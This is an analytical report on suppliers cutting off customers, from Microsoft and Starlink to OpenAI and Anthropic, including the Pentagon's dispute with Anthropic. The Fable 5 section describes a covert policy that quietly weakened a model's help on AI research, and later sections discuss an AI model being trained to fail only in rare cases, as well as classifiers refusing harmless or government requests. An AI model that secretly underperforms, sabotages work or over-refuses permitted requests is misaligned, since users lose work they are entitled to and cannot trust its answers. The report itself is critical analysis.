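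Smith also wrote that Microsoft had never looked at the ministry's content. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. These records can show how much a customer stores and which services it buys, but not whether the files are recorded phone calls. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access under its privacy commitments. Without that reporting, Microsoft would probably have relied on its first review, which had found nothing wrong. An AI developer that keeps customers' prompts can investigate more directly, but one that sells through a reseller and never sees the traffic would be in much the same position as Microsoft.

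The second review took almost six weeks, which gave the unit time to prepare. Within days of the Guardian's article, the unit appears to have moved the intercepted calls out of the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian text republished by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The cutoff may have enforced Microsoft's terms, but there is little reason to think it stopped the surveillance.

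Employees had protested for months, and a dozen were fired or arrested, according to The New Arab. Smith's memo acknowledged that many employees cared about the subject, so the protests probably helped to keep it on the company's agenda. But Microsoft changed its position only after the Guardian published specific allegations that the company could check. The partial cutoff did not satisfy critics. In December a coalition of legal experts and human rights groups warned Microsoft that it could face civil and criminal liability over its Israeli military contracts, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*.

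### How the three cutoffs compare

| | Karim Khan | Nayara Energy | Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | US sanctions on one person | EU sanctions on the company | Press investigation, after employee protests |
| Time from trigger to cutoff | 14 weeks at most | 10 days at most | 50 days |
| Known investigation beforehand | Discussions with the court | None | Review of business records, with outside lawyers |
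| What was cut off | One person's account | The company's email, data and other services | Certain subscriptions |
| Chance to appeal | Challenge the sanctions in a US court | Sue Microsoft in India | No formal route made public; Microsoft discussed the decision with the ministry |

Microsoft investigated most thoroughly when no law required it to act. Sanctions name their target, so a supplier only has to work out whether the law applies to it, and it can be penalized for delay. A supplier that makes its own decision must be able to defend it to the customer, which in this case was a government ministry. An AI developer that suspects misuse by an important customer may also want to investigate for weeks. That would be far too slow in an AI emergency, and publicity during the review could give the customer time to move elsewhere.

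Nayara's appeal worked much faster than those of WikiLeaks and Parler. Nayara could argue that Microsoft had misread the law, before a court in a country where Microsoft has a large business. Khan could not have won much by suing Microsoft, because American law required it to stop serving him. Sanctioned ICC officials have to challenge the sanctions instead, and three ICC judges are doing so, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

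### Promises to European customers, and the move to openDesk

Khan's case alarmed European governments that depended on the same software. Milward told the British MPs that Microsoft had promised in its contracts to support government customers and was willing to defend them in American courts. The company had also set up a governance structure to let the EU scrutinize its operations more closely, and offered Azure Local, a version of its cloud that can run disconnected for a time.

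Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, objected that the US government can put more pressure on Microsoft than anyone else. Milward answered that a company that willingly cut off customers "would not have a business for very long". Maynard's objection is still strong. Microsoft does have a commercial interest in keeping customers, but promising to fight an order in court does not allow it to ignore the order while the case continues. A disconnected system offers more practical protection, since it can keep working for some time without Microsoft's cooperation.

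The ICC decided to replace Microsoft's workplace software with openDesk, a German open-source package, because it feared further American reprisals, according to heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*, which cited Handelsblatt. By September 2026 the court had switched, found emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance, and paid staff months in advance, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cited the Financial Times.

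Some governments are testing alternatives to Microsoft, but most of this work is at an early stage. The Dutch government is trying out its own workplace software and expects a first release at the end of 2027 (Haslam, *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft*, 2026). Switzerland is running a trial of openDesk, reportedly because of concerns about sovereignty and resilience (Kobie, *Switzerland edges away from Microsoft with OpenDesk trial*, 2026). The trial will cost about $11 million (TechSpot, *Switzerland is paying $11 million to stop using Outlook and Teams*, 2026). The Swiss army's Cyber Command planned to move all its staff to openDesk by October 2026 (ICTjournal, *Le Commandement Cyber abandonne Microsoft Office au profit d'une alternative open source*, 2026).

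A European supplier can also drop a customer. In September 2026 ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the ICC for fear of American sanctions, according to CNews. The United States had not yet imposed sanctions on the court as a whole, so ProcoliX went further than the sanctions required. A customer that uses open-source software can keep running its own copy whatever the supplier does, but it still needs servers, network connections and a bank.

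### American sanctions on the whole court

The United States had continued to sanction court officials. The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026) reported that sanctioned judges lost Google accounts and credit cards. On 18 August 2026 the United States also sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer. No Peace Without Justice (2026), an advocacy group, said that banks and service providers worldwide routinely overcomply with such sanctions by closing accounts. This time the Treasury gave suppliers until 17 September to wind down their dealings, under OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026), whereas Microsoft had given Nayara no such notice.

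On 9 October the United States sanctioned the entire court. The US government objected to the court's claim of jurisdiction over crimes by Americans abroad (Human Rights Watch, *US Sanctions International Criminal Court*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the sanctions would cripple the court's "ability to operate" (Gore-Langton, *Trump administration sanctions International Criminal Court*, 2026).

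But on the same day, the Treasury issued a licence with no end date that lets American technology companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant revealed this, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). After the invasion of Ukraine, companies had waited six weeks for a comparable exemption covering Russia. The licence came too late to influence ProcoliX or the court's own departure from Microsoft, and it allows companies to serve the court but doesn't require them to.

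Payments may be harder to protect. *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) describes the October measures as a six-month ultimatum to the court and its supporters. In November, the Dutch government was still looking for a way to maintain the court's international payments before the measures take effect in March, according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026). Foreign minister Tom Berendsen called finding a solution "challenging".

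## AI developers cut off countries, competitors and customers

Sanctions determined whom Microsoft cut off in the Khan and Nayara cases, but AI developers have mostly chosen their own targets. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have blocked users in China, Chinese-owned companies abroad and commercial rivals. These cutoffs were not made in an emergency, so they are evidence of how developers use their control over access when they have time to think.

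### OpenAI blocks API traffic from China

OpenAI had never offered its services in China, but developers there used its models through the API. In late June 2024, OpenAI gave them about two weeks' notice that on 9 July it would start blocking API traffic from countries it did not support, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024).

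The rule already existed, and OpenAI barely explained why it was now enforcing it. A spokeswoman told BNN Bloomberg (2024) only that the company was taking "additional steps" to block traffic from unsupported regions. Many Chinese developers could probably manage the loss, because Alibaba and Zhipu AI immediately offered their own models as replacements.

The warnings also reached people who said they were using the API legitimately. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk (2024) described complaints from one user who worked only in the United States and Ukraine and another in Spain and Switzerland, all countries OpenAI supported. The Decoder reported on a developer who ran several projects and could not tell which one had triggered the warning. After repeated enquiries, OpenAI's support team said the traffic that triggered it came from China or Hong Kong. This traffic was about 5% of the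 developer's total and apparently came through a Cloudflare service. Two weeks' notice gave such customers a chance to find the cause before they lost service, whereas in an AI emergency they would probably have to do so after being cut off.

OpenAI blocked access in China in July, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. But people in China had long used virtual private networks, third-party apps and proxy servers to get around its restrictions, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security.

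### Anthropic bans customers by ownership

Anthropic's terms also excluded China, but Chinese companies kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to close this gap. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars a company from using Claude, wherever it operates, if companies headquartered in an unsupported region own more than half of it. The Decoder noted that this could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. The rule took effect immediately, according to Morton's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-owned firms from AI services over security concerns*.

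Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also said Chinese companies could use Claude to improve their own models and compete with American companies. The first argument, about security, is reasonable, but in the second Anthropic describes a commercial threat to itself as well as a danger to others.

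The ban suggests that Anthropic was willing to lose substantial revenue over a risk that had not yet become an emergency. An executive put the effect on Anthropic's revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote of "several hundred million dollars" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), as quoted by NDTV. Amodei was then in a dispute with the Pentagon and had reason to stress the company's patriotism, but even the lower figure is far more than Amazon gave up when it suspended Parler.

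### How Chinese companies kept access to Claude

The rule has been hard to enforce. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They allegedly did this to distil it, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The developers bought access from resellers that spread their traffic over many accounts on Anthropic's API and outside clouds. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

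Large companies also had simpler routes to Claude. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, and others had used workarounds to reach it, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). These included overseas subsidiaries, private networks and Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. ByteDance was among the companies involved, as Chang (2026) also reported in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*. Anthropic responded by stepping up detection and closing accounts, but it depends partly on the reseller to spot such customers on Azure and Amazon's Bedrock.

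Anthropic updated its policy again on 12 November 2026. Access from an unsupported region can now lead to an identity check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Some users said Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified with a Chinese passport, while others kept access. The published rule concerns where people live and who owns a company, so closing an account over a passport alone would go beyond it. The reports don't establish why Anthropic closed these accounts.

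More identity checks could make a future emergency cutoff more precise than the one in June 2026. But a well-funded group that already runs thousands of false accounts would probably keep its access for some time after a targeted ban. If the danger were severe enough, that delay would be a reason to cut off everyone.

### Windsurf and OpenAI lose access to Claude

Anthropic has also cut off companies for commercial reasons. In early June 2025 it removed most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding tool. In a statement now published as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf complained that it had received less than a week's notice, although it wanted to keep the models and was willing to pay. It could not buy enough capacity elsewhere in time, so it stopped offering the affected models directly to free users, who could still connect their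 own Anthropic accounts. It also promoted Google's Gemini at a discount.

Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude after press reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that these reports were the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and added that computing capacity was limited. Limited capacity alone does not explain why Anthropic chose Windsurf. Other coding tools, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot, appeared to have direct access to the newest Claude models, according to The American Bazaar. Anthropic had also launched a competing product, Claude Code, in February 2025.

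Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) reported that, as far as anyone outside the companies knew, Windsurf was still independent when Anthropic restricted its access to Claude. Anthropic disrupted its customer's business for about six weeks because of a planned purchase that OpenAI never completed. Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought Windsurf instead, and by 16 July Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer Claude model.

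On 1 August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. According to Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, Anthropic had found OpenAI's engineers using Claude Code before the release of their next model, GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". Those terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI replied that it used the access for standard benchmarking and safety improvements.

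Anthropic's ban on building competitors mainly protects its business. Enforcing the ban can also affect safety, because developers and outside researchers need access to a model to compare its safeguards with those of other models. A developer that wanted to avoid an unfavorable comparison could use the same contract term to cut off access.

Anthropic acted quickly in both cases, but its contracts and commercial interests favoured the decision. These cases are therefore weak evidence that a developer would act as quickly against its interests. In an AI emergency, a developer might have to withdraw its most profitable model while competitors kept selling theirs.

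### Hidden limits on AI research in Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually strict safety classifiers. If a classifier flagged a request about hacking or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead, and the user would see a notice. But Anthropic had set up Fable 5 to give weaker help with developing frontier AI without telling the user.

Anthropic disclosed the limits in the model's 319-page system card, a document describing its abilities and risks. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. The limits covered work such as building the systems used to train large models. The methods included changing the user's prompt before the model processed it and adjusting the model's internal calculations. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1%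 of organisations.

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company was concerned about speeding up other developers that might lack adequate safeguards. Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but the company expected the most dangerous developers to ignore them. This safety argument is coherent, but the policy would also have slowed Anthropic's competitors while its own researchers could keep using the model. Sharon Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, made this objection and warned that the policy would increase the imbalance of power.

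Researchers who often support Anthropic on safety also objected. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Others worried that academics could no longer measure the model reliably, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, except those made through the API, which are refused with a reason.

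Anthropic apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". Its message, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden safeguard could cover fewer requests and be ready sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic warned that, with the move to a visible safeguard, its classifiers might block more harmless requests while it refined them. Fable 5's visible filters were already prone to this. The Understanding AI article reports that asking the model "What is protein?" led to a downgrade to Opus 4.8.

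Even so, the critics were right about the secrecy. Customers who are told they have lost access can complain, appeal or move to another supplier, and outsiders can see how often it happens. Fable 5's users would have received answers that looked complete. They might have blamed themselves for the poor results, published false measurements of the model or built products on bad advice. Anthropic would also have struggled to find requests it had wrongly flagged, because the users affected would not have known to report them. A low estimated rate of interference would not have solved this problem, since users still could not have told whether their own answers were affected.

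Publishing the policy in the system card was less deceptive than keeping it completely secret, and it let critics force a change. But a customer who reads a general disclosure learns only that interference is possible.

Hidden measures may look more attractive in an AI emergency because open ones can alert their targets. When Microsoft publicly reviewed Unit 8200's account, the unit had time to move its data, and a hacker who sees a refusal learns that the developer has noticed. A short, secret restriction on a few identified attackers would be much easier to justify than one on a whole field of research. Someone other than the developer would still need to check afterwards that it had restricted the right people.

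Anthropic had also hidden one of its regional controls. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported that a security researcher found Claude Code secretly marking some requests based on the time zone of the user's computer. An Anthropic employee confirmed this, called it an experiment from March and said the next version would remove it.

### Account bans for hacking, propaganda and copying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish misuse reports that describe disabling accounts used for hacking or covert propaganda. These bans are narrower than a country block and seldom attract protest, because the developer has evidence of what a particular customer did.

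In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Over the next ten days or so, it investigated the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. The attackers had already succeeded against a small number of targets. The investigation was faster than Microsoft's second review of Unit 8200, but still slow for an AI emergency.

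Developers can detect copying before it achieves its purpose. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic identified the company from technical records of the requests and compared their timing with MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The campaign produced 13 million exchanges in total, and Anthropic has not disclosed how long it took to detect or stop it.

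Anthropic shares technical signs of such campaigns with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. This makes it harder for a banned group to move to another supplier, but it also means other companies may act on Anthropic's mistakes. Several of Parler's suppliers similarly relied on Amazon's accusations when they stopped serving it.

Anthropic and OpenAI let suspended users appeal, but each company decides appeals against its own bans. This may be adequate for someone who can use another model in the meantime. A business that has built its product on one model could suffer serious losses before it got an answer, even if the developer eventually admitted a mistake.

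### Developers rarely withdraw a leading model by choice

Frontier developers now routinely ban particular accounts and alert governments. But there seems to be no well-documented case in which one withdrew its leading model for safety reasons without being ordered to, after customers had come to depend on it and before a replacement was ready. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 only after a US government order, according to *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026).

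The closest counterexample is probably OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025. The update made the model excessively flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. This shows that a developer can quickly admit a fault in a very popular product. But OpenAI had the previous version ready, so it could withdraw the update without taking the service away from users. Google made a similarly limited correction in February 2024. After Gemini produced historically inaccurate images of people, Google paused its ability to generate images of people and kept the rest of Gemini available.

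The developers of Tay and Galactica withdrew them completely, but few customers relied on either model yet. A developer that still has an older model in service can make a partial withdrawal in an AI emergency too, if the older model doesn't have the same fault. Anthropic's classifiers already send risky requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Developers have found it easier to hold back a dangerous model before anyone uses it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos to the public because it was so good at hacking, according to Understanding AI. Anthropic gave up potential sales, but it broke no customer's product and owed no refunds. Two months later it began selling the public a model with the same hacking abilities, Fable 5, and relied on its classifiers to keep people from using those abilities.

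## Military dependence on one supplier: Starlink in Ukraine and Claude at the Pentagon

An army that depends on one supplier can lose part of its ability to fight if that supplier withdraws during an operation. Ukraine came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and Musk reportedly ordered a cutoff during a Ukrainian offensive in 2022. In 2026 the Pentagon said that Anthropic might do something similar with Claude, and Anthropic replied that it had no means to do so.

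A Starlink terminal is a small dish that exchanges signals with satellites passing overhead. SpaceX divides the ground into hexagonal cells and uses software to decide which cells have service. It can also block individual terminals. SpaceX staff in the United States can therefore cut off service along a stretch of front line.

### The refusal near Crimea

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink, lost their connection near the coast and washed ashore. In the biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast.

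Musk denied this when an excerpt from the book appeared. He said coverage there had never been active, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because SpaceX would have become complicit in "a major act of war". Isaacson then corrected his account, saying he had mistakenly thought Musk set the policy on the night of the attack. Musk said the policy was older, that the Ukrainians had not known about it, and that he had only reaffirmed it that night.

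According to the corrected account, Musk declined to extend Starlink coverage rather than cutting off existing service. The distinction made little difference to the Ukrainians, who had launched the drones believing they had coverage. The correction relies on Musk's own later explanation, but nobody disputes that Ukraine asked for coverage and Musk refused.

Musk later added that American sanctions barred SpaceX from providing service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to switch it on. The law may therefore also have prevented SpaceX from activating the service, but the first reason Musk gave was his fear of escalation.

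### The reported order at Kherson

*Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory from Russia*, a Reuters report from July 2025, describes a more serious episode. In late September 2022, as Ukrainian troops advanced in the Kherson region, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson, and staff deactivated at least 100 terminals, according to three people familiar with the order. If this account is right, Musk unilaterally cut off a service that soldiers were using in battle.

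A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces told Reuters that the blackout stopped troops from surrounding a Russian position in the town of Beryslav. Reconnaissance drones lost their links, and artillery units struggled to aim. Ukraine still recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson that autumn. One of Reuters' sources said Musk feared that a Ukrainian advance could provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons.

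SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong. The account of the order relies on unnamed sources, and no document has become public. The outages are better supported, because the Financial Times reported in October 2022 that Ukrainian troops were losing Starlink as they advanced. At the time, SpaceX was limiting coverage in occupied territory to keep Russian forces from using Starlink, so Ukrainian troops who advanced quickly could have moved beyond the area with service. This could explain some of the outages, but not an order to deactivate terminals.

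Musk had some reason to worry about nuclear war in both episodes, and a private company has no general duty to help with an attack. But he was weighing a risk that governments have diplomats, intelligence services and generals to assess, and Ukraine had no way to challenge his decision. Matthew Prince had similar freedom when he dropped the Daily Stormer from Cloudflare, but the stakes were lower because the customer lost only a website. If Musk had told Ukraine in advance about his limits on Starlink's use, its commanders could at least have planned around them.

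### Who has controlled Starlink since then

SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. The Pentagon confirmed in June that it had signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, but did not publish the terms. In July, the New York Times reported, citing two unnamed people, that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where they would work.

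For those terminals, the contract moved the decision from Musk to the US government. Ukraine had more than 42,000 terminals by then, so most remained under other arrangements. SpaceX also still ran the satellites, so the contract limited its authority to cut service more than its ability to do so. Ukraine now also had to worry that the US government might cut service. In February 2025 Reuters reported that, during talks over Ukrainian minerals, American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink. Musk denied the report and wrote the next month that Starlink would "never turn off its terminals", whatever he thought of policy on Ukraine.

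In early 2026 SpaceX used its control of Starlink to help Ukraine. Russian forces had obtained terminals through intermediaries and were mounting some on attack drones. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked SpaceX to stop this. The company restricted terminals that moved above a set speed, and in February Ukraine introduced a whitelist so that only registered terminals would work in the country. Ukrainian officials and Russian military bloggers said that Russian units had lost service. Some Ukrainian units that had not registered in time also lost it. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that Ukrainian counterattacks that month probably took advantage of the disruption.

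The whitelist allowed a fairly precise cutoff because Ukraine could tell SpaceX which terminals were its own. Anthropic had no comparable list of its users' nationalities when it received the export-control order in June.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

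In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since they treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

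Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

In this case the customer was cutting off the supplier. Some agencies blocked Claude immediately, but the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out, although Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon apparently relied on Claude too heavily to drop it at once, even as Hegseth called Anthropic a risk to national security.

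The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for his ban on all business with Anthropic. At a hearing on 24 March, Anthropic's lawyer pointed out that the concession came 25 days after a post that more than 13 million people had read, according to S&P Global. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Although it began with a social media post, much of this resembles overcompliance with sanctions.

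### The government's fear of a shutdown

The Pentagon's case depended mainly on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote it on 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the designation. In a court filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the government repeated the memo's central argument that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "before or during ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt that someone was crossing its red lines.

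Michael had some reasons for concern. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record connect this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael also said that Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. An officer in a crisis would understandably not want to depend on such a call.

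However, Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in that operation, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. The call would have concerned only two kinds of use that the contract already prohibited. Axios' *Judge questions Pentagon's "troubling" Anthropic actions* reported that the government called Anthropic's demands an "operational veto". A contractual limit gives a supplier grounds to object, but it is a veto only if the supplier can enforce it during an operation.

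### Why Anthropic says it has no kill switch

Anthropic gave the court a detailed account of how Claude runs on military systems:

1. Anthropic supplies a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the model, partly with prompts that imitate real work, and decide whether to approve it.
3. Once installed, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot reach it to alter it or shut it down.
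4. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring tool records risk scores for them, but Anthropic cannot see those either, and the tool cannot block anything.
5. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which goes through the same tests and approval.

Anthropic therefore had no technical means to enforce its two limits or to learn directly whether the Pentagon was breaking them. In its commercial service, by contrast, safety classifiers can block requests. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

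Anthropic's own executives gave the technical account, but the government did not contradict it. At the March hearing, the government conceded it had no evidence that Anthropic could update a model on Pentagon systems without consent, though it said an audit was under way. On 17 March, Michael had sworn that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

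### Two laws, two courts and opposite results

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. Both cases began on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenge to Trump's and Hegseth's orders and to the designation under an older procurement law. The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

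Lin suspended the orders before her on 26 March. Her injunction still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude by lawful means, and Anthropic had not asked for more. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that "this is not a case about forcing" the Pentagon to do business with the company. On 8 April the Washington court declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios reported that, as a result, Anthropic was shut out of new Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies.

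On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The older law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She relied partly on *Vullo*, the Supreme Court's ruling on informal pressure, to reject the argument that a business dispute involves no protected speech.

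Lin also found that the government's conduct was inconsistent with its stated fear. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, officials were discussing how agencies could use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

The Washington court ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 law also covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that this requires no bad motive. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the court observed that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. According to Bot Mutiny, the court accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but thought these made no difference.

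Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or be called a security threat.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The Pentagon and its contractors must keep Claude out of defence work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban. Reporters expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

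On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

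### The leverage a supplier keeps

Anthropic has much the stronger argument on whether it could shut down Claude in the middle of an operation. The government abandoned its claim that the company could, and the court record contains no explanation of how such a shutdown would work. The Pentagon had credited Anthropic with roughly the power that Musk had over Starlink, whose terminals work only while SpaceX keeps the network running.

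The government's argument about new versions is stronger. The Washington court answered Anthropic's point about the kill switch by noting that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use models "trapped in amber". AI improves so quickly that an army using last year's model may be at a disadvantage. Anthropic could withhold its next model, or train it to refuse more requests. But the Pentagon could keep the old version while it looked for another supplier, so this leverage would take months to have an effect and, though useful in a negotiation, would do little to stop an operation already under way.

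A hidden change is harder to rule out. At the appeal hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon's tests would probably catch a model that refused ordinary military tasks, but they might miss one trained to fail only in rare circumstances. However, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only reason for treating Claude differently. A company planning secret sabotage would have had little reason to announce its objections and lose a contract.

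The Pentagon uses Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners, and the companies operating the computers it runs on can presumably shut it off too. The court rulings concern what Anthropic could do, so they provide little evidence about whether a cloud company could be pressured to cut off service or might choose to do so itself.

The contractual limits were also fairer to the customer than Musk's decisions. The Pentagon knew about them before it used Claude and could have chosen another supplier, whereas Ukraine reportedly learned of Musk's limits when its equipment stopped working. The Pentagon could still reasonably object to the limits, since elected governments are supposed to decide how a country fights, but that is a reason to buy from someone else. Lin made this point in March, saying the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude".

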